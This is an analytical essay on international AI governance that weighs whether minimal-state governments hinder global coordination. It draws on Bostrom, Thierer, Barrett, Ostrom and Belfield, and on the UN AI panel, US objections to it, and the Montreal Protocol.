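In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues expected one body to struggle with all these demands and proposed dividing the work. The UN would lead a broad assessment of AI, because it can bring in countries from every region. A smaller, independent group of scientists would continue Bengio's work on the risks of the most advanced systems, where speed and technical depth matter most.

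The outcome looks much like this plan, since both assessments now exist, but the division of labour is less clear than Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wanted. The UN panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, a central subject of the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio leads one body and co-chairs the other. This overlap brings the Safety Report's findings to governments that had no part in producing it. It also means that when the two bodies agree, a minister should not treat their views as independent.

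Having two bodies still gives some protection if one loses support. The International AI Safety Report depends on Britain's AI institute for its secretariat, which a British government could stop supporting. The UN panel depends on the General Assembly and on donors. The resolution gave it no dedicated budget, only help from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. The acknowledgements in its preliminary report name the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private foundation. The IPCC has survived on voluntary contributions for decades, but many more governments are involved in its work.

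The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins that September, when it "may" decide whether the panel's terms continue. The members' terms run until early 2029. The resolution does not specify what happens if governments fail to agree at the review. Supporters could argue that the panel continues until the Assembly closes it, while opponents could argue that it needs a new mandate.

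## Whether minimal-state governments hinder global coordination

A scientific panel can warn governments of a danger, but for some dangers most governments must then act together. Critics of limited government charge that it gets in the way. They have in mind the minimal state in the looser sense, a government that keeps few assessors and rejects binding rules. Their charge has three parts:

- such a government cannot verify what other countries are doing, because it has no specialists to check their reports;
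- it cannot make credible promises about private companies, because it has no legal power over them;
- it cannot carry out an agreement, because it has no agency to license, inspect or punish.

A government's ability to keep its promises matters more for AI than for some older dangers. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, each could keep its word by giving orders to its own armed forces. Private companies develop most leading AI models, so a government can keep a promise to prevent a certain kind of training run only if it can stop companies from starting one.

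### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), offers the most dramatic support for the charge. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

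Suppose physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would have failed, because someone would have leaked the method or rediscovered it. Nobody could have removed all the world's glass and metal. Among billions of people, a few hundred would probably have been willing to destroy a city, enough to ruin civilisation.

The hypothesis is that continued technical progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation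 here means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

| Source of danger | Bostrom's example | What could prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs from household materials | Extremely effective policing in every country |
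| Powerful states gain by attacking | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Agreements that states cannot safely break |
| Many small harmful acts add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Rules that most large emitters obey |
| A new technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution by the first to use it and by those who follow |

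Minimal states matter most if one release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, because a single country without safeguards would then endanger all the others. Bostrom writes that a state which refused the safeguards, perhaps because it valued freedom or privacy too highly, would be "a delinquent member of the international community". He compares such a state, even one that governs well in other respects, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

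He argues that international agreements can take decades, while a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow, so safeguards might have to exist before anyone knew they were needed. This makes it harder for a government to answer the charge by saying it will act once the danger is clear.

However, the argument depends on a hypothesis that Bostrom regards as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The argument also applies to far more than minimal states. To illustrate adequate policing, Bostrom describes a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. No democracy comes close to such surveillance, so a country with high taxes, large ministries and strong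 privacy laws would fail this standard as badly as a libertarian one.

Bostrom notes that risk assessment reduces a danger only if it leads to some other measure, so hiring more assessors would not satisfy him.

### Thierer's denial

The fullest denial comes from Thierer (2023), a free-market writer who advocates permissionless innovation. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, he considers whether global controls on AI are practical and whether they might create worse dangers than they prevent. He concludes that a global regulator would be "both unwise and unlikely to work".

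Thierer doubts that global control of AI would work because countries will not give up AI while their rivals advance, and may cheat if they promise to. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and immediately began a huge secret programme to develop them. South Africa and Iraq also ignored the convention. More than thirty countries refused to join the 1997 treaty against landmines. Thierer expects AI to be even harder to control, because computer code is information and researchers can do some of the work on ordinary computers. Inspectors already struggle to track physical materials. In 2023 they found that about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had disappeared from a site in Libya.

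He thinks a global regulator would be unwise because it would have to watch researchers everywhere. The same science can produce a weapon or a medical robot, so inspectors would have to monitor work on both, and scientists might abandon useful projects. A government with such powers could also use them for repression. A country that stopped developing military AI might escape one danger but become defenceless against a rival that continued.

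Thierer would rely instead on constant communication, like the direct line between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He also wants professional standards without legal force, agreements among small groups of willing countries, and warnings from developers who notice a problem first. He accepts narrow export controls and some precautionary rules for autonomous weapons.

His examples of cheating are good evidence against unverified promises but weaker evidence against verification, since the biological weapons convention has no inspectors. The 1993 chemical weapons convention does have them, and its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Thierer also suggests an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or its counterpart for civil aviation, and describes both as quasi-autonomous non-governmental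 organisations. But governments founded both by treaty, and IAEA inspectors work under binding agreements, so his models depend on the kind of commitment he expects to fail.

He ends with the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life might end before the year 2000 unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. No world government emerged, and the catastrophe did not happen. Bostrom would answer that the world was lucky. A single period without nuclear war cannot show whether the risk was small or large. Governments also spent much of that period negotiating limits on weapons.

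### What one state can block

Both writers tend to treat coordination as a single problem. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes several kinds of global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped pay for them. A single country can supply a best-shot good for all, such as deflecting an asteroid. For a weakest-link good, the country that contributes least sets the level for everyone. Smallpox, for example, threatened the whole world until vaccinators stopped it in the last infected country, Somalia, in 1977.

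Knowledge about risks is largely a best-shot good. If one institute discovers that a public model can help design a pathogen and publishes this, every government can use the finding. Containing the danger is often a weakest-link good, because criminals can work from the country with the poorest safeguards.

Suppose five states would each gain 5 from containing a danger, but containment works only if each spends 2 on safeguards. If all five do, each comes out 3 ahead. If one withholds its 2, containment fails and the other four each lose 2.

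The state that withholds also gives up a net gain of 3, so it needs a reason. It may have no assessors and wrongly value containment at 1, have no agency that could put the safeguards into effect, or doubt that the others will contribute. A state that risks 2 to gain 5 should contribute only if it sees at least a 40% chance that all four others will. If their decisions are independent, each must be about 80% reliable. With 193 countries instead of five, each of the others must be about 99.5% reliable. Doubts about a few governments' competence could therefore prevent an agreement that everyone wants.

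The four willing states could each pay 0.5 to cover the fifth state's share and still come out 2.5 ahead. This works if the fifth government lacks money or staff, but it may not if that government objects to safeguards on principle or hopes to gain an advantage over the rest.

Now suppose the five states need an assessment that costs 6. If one state gains 8 from it, that state will fund it alone, even if a minimal state contributes nothing, and the others can read it for free. If each state gains only 5, none will fund it alone, although together they would gain 25. They then have to share the cost, and if one refuses, each of the others pays 1.5 instead of 1.2. Those four would still gain more than they pay, so one refusal does not block the assessment.

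Barrett's other categories fill in the rest of the picture:

| Kind of benefit | Example for AI | Can one minimal state block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | Testing a public model and publishing the results | No, unless it controls access to what others need to study |
| Total effort | Worldwide research on safety | No, but it makes the total smaller |
| Weakest-link | Keeping a dangerous model out of criminals' hands | Yes, if someone can build, steal or release the model there |
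| Mutual restraint | Not building a certain AI weapon | Yes, if it is one of the countries able to build it |
| Common standards | Shared methods for testing models | Rarely, though a country with a large market can promote its own |

A country's AI developers and computing power thus matter at least as much as the size of its government. A minimal state without AI developers could do little to stop an agreement on training the most capable models, though companies might try to move there. The United States and China, which hold most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, could each wreck such an agreement alone, whatever their philosophy of government.

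### Reagan and the ozone layer

Governments that favour a small state sometimes accept binding global rules. President Reagan came to office promising less regulation, yet his administration backed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some officials resisted, and the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people protect themselves with hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan overruled the sceptics, and the Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 in 1988.

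The calculation was unusually easy. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion, mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefit would have been about $1.4 trillion. The largest manufacturer, DuPont, was working on substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members comply, much as the four states in the example could pay the fifth.

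Reagan's government wanted fewer rules but still employed thousands of scientists who could measure the ozone layer and estimate the damage. The case therefore shows that leaders who believe in limited government can support a global treaty, but not that a government without such experts could have judged the treaty or enforced it.

In 1982 Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, objecting to the powers it gave an international authority over deep-sea mining. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, left enforcement to each member's own agencies. Leaders who favor limited government may find it easier to accept a shared limit than a new body that manages a resource.

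Monitoring has also supported the ozone treaty since then. In 2018 a team led by American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Every country benefited from monitoring that only a few carried out. AI has no equivalent of air samples, so outsiders cannot detect a forbidden training run this way.

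### Washington's objections to global AI governance

The American position on AI hardened in stages. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The next month Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might therefore stay out of any global agreement on how to deal with AI disasters.

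In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's forty members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, not to the panel. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel first met less than three weeks after its members' terms began. Barrett's categories would predict this, because the panel supplies knowledge and other countries could go ahead without American consent.

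In September 2026 the United States urged a hands-off approach to AI regulation at a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). This position is consistent with a belief in minimal government, but American officials have given several other reasons for it, with different implications.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). But a general dislike of government does not explain much of the record, because the US administration he represented also made drastic use of state power when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its most capable models.

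The American delegate began the objection to the panel "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Neither body can make rules, so opposition to regulation alone does not explain the objection, which concerned who should deal with AI. The delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which left room for a different design.

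The delegate also invoked rivalry, speaking of technologies that would decide "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". *Trump Abruptly Delays AI Regulation Executive Order* (Lee, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Trump postponed an order on giving the government access to new AI models before release, amid concern that it would weaken the American lead over China. Less than two weeks later he signed an order that kept such access voluntary. A government driven by rivalry might accept limits that it could verify and that bound China equally, while one driven by ideology would refuse even those.

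**Commercial interest.** A July 2025 order made worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models a policy goal, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) pairs a rejection of global governance with a plan to sell partners "sovereign" AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said of the infrastructure that American companies would supply, "They build it; it's yours."

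Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia attended the G20 meeting and supported the American case against strict rules, according to Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta urged countries not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and in which Meta wants to lead. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the G20 officials to set up safety tests, Insurance Journal reported.

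The administration also doubts that the largest dangers are real. CSIS notes that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". In the example of five states, a government that values containment at almost nothing has no reason to spend 2 on it. Whether it is right to value containment so low depends on evidence, and a lack of independent assessors could do the most harm by limiting that evidence.

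Public statements cannot show how much each motive matters in private, but rivalry and sovereignty explain more of the record than a wish for a small state does. They also fit earlier American decisions made under presidents who did not favor a minimal state. The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty under President Clinton and rejected a ban on autonomous weapons under President Biden.

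### Strong states can obstruct too

China has a powerful state and presents itself as a supporter of global AI governance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China voted for the members of the UN panel and urged them to make capacity-building a "core issue", which appeals to developing countries that want access to AI.

China gives up little by taking these positions. Supporting a new organisation does not oblige China to admit inspectors to its laboratories, and an organisation based in Shanghai would increase Chinese influence over the rules. China's record on scrutiny gives some reason for caution, since in July 2021 it rejected the World Health Organization's plan for a second investigation in China into the origins of Covid-19.

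The Soviet biological weapons programme is a stronger example. Only a state that was both highly capable and secretive could have run it and hidden it for so long. The capacity that lets a government carry out an agreement also lets it violate one on a large scale. Foreigners have more ways to discover a violation in a country with a free press, independent courts and private researchers, even if its government employs few inspectors.

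The clearest case of one government blocking verification came in July 2001, when the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors would miss violations while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of the country's own defensive research. The United States had enormous expertise and obstructed the agreement for security and commercial reasons.

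At the Security Council in September 2025, Yoshua Bengio stressed that countries which do not trust each other need agreements they can verify. He described work on software and hardware for this purpose (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). Such tools would help with both strong and minimal states, provided that their governments allowed them to be used.

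### Cooperation without a central authority

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found that people can often cooperate without a ruler. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that shared pastures and irrigation water for centuries without exhausting them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let residents send only as many cows to the common summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine.

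Ostrom later applied this reasoning to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and companies should not wait for a perfect global treaty. Several decision-making bodies can try different rules and learn from one another, and if one fails, the others can continue. The early internet worked partly this way. Engineers agreed on technical standards through what they called "rough consensus and running code", and Thierer expects similar methods to help with AI.

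Ostrom's work supports decentralised rules more than it supports having few rules. Törbel, a Swiss village she studied, had grazing limits, monitoring and fines. Its villagers could also see one another's cows, whereas a government cannot see what another country's data centre is doing. Internet standards were even easier to maintain because a computer that ignored them could not communicate with the rest, while an AI company that ignores a safety limit may gain customers. Decentralised cooperation therefore suits common standards and research, where each contribution helps, better than it suits preventing a danger that a single participant could cause by refusing to cooperate.

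The strongest reason to prefer it anyway is fear of world government. Bostrom concedes that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might end political progress for good, because no country would be left to try something better. A world government would also be further from its citizens than any national government. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok calls global totalitarianism an existential risk in itself. Thierer cites that essay and the economist Robin Hanson's reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, to argue that Bostrom gave such drawbacks too little weight.

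The two sides weigh the risk of devastation against the risk of tyranny differently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilisation faces devastation which only a global authority could prevent, and that lasting tyranny would be half as bad. The authority is then worth creating only if the chance that it becomes tyrannical is below 20%. Nobody knows either probability, and someone who considers permanent tyranny as bad as devastation would set the limit at 10%.

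The objection is weaker when the authority has fewer powers. The IAEA can inspect nuclear sites and report violations, but it has no army and cannot arrest anyone. A body that only checked AI data centres would be easier to control than a world police force, though it could still leak commercial secrets or favour its most powerful members.

### Belfield's route from national rules to an agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper posted publicly in 2025, proposes to build such a body from the bottom up. The NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield's plan has four parts:

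1. **National regulation.** Companies would tell their government before a very large training run. Over time the government would require a risk assessment, better protection against theft, audits of data centres, and permission to train or release the riskiest models.
2. **An international AI agency.** It would grow out of the network of national AI institutes, bring their rules into line, check that members enforced them, and share AI's benefits.
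3. **An agreement on chips.** Only countries with rules that the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips.
4. **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and private companies would train the most capable models together.

Starting with national regulation directly addresses the objection that minimal states hinder global coordination. An international agency cannot certify rules that do not exist, so each member must first have the power to make and keep promises about how its companies will behave. Governments would also benefit from the early steps even if the later ones failed.

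Belfield relies on the physical side of AI, which Thierer plays down. Code is easy to copy, but training the largest models takes huge data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three capable companies worldwide, whereas controlled nuclear goods have between six and 59 manufacturers each. An auditor could also check for secret training runs without seeing a company's work, by sending a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with such a run.

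The agreement on chips would change the incentives in the example of five states. A government that values containment at only 1 will not spend 2 on it. But if refusing also means losing chips worth 4, it does better to contribute, even if it thinks the danger is exaggerated. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked the same way.

The plan depends on a large assumption, which Belfield states openly, that the best models will keep needing more and more computing power. The case weakens if developers find much more efficient methods or learn to spread training across many small sites. DeepSeek's low-cost training run and the growing use of computing power after training both suggest that the case is weakening. Controls on chips might still delay the most advanced systems, but they would do less to limit a capable model that anyone can already download.

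Fairness is another difficulty. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the existing nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, and countries without nuclear weapons were offered help with peaceful nuclear energy. Many of those countries think the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. Developing countries, which have demanded a full part in AI governance, may be equally suspicious of a system in which the United States and its allies build the strongest models and decide who may buy chips. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the joint project, so China could see the earlier phases as an attempt to defeat it and respond by building its own supply chain faster.

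The first step is the greatest obstacle in 2026. Belfield wrote when American rules still seemed likely to expand, but the US government has since abandoned its plan for compulsory reporting and made early testing voluntary. Its policy of selling partners independent AI infrastructure also lets them buy chips without joining, when access to those chips was meant to be the reward for joining.

Other governments could begin coordinating without the United States. The EU can already demand information from companies that sell AI models in Europe, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Using that position to press the United States would be risky for Europe, which depends on American technology and military protection.
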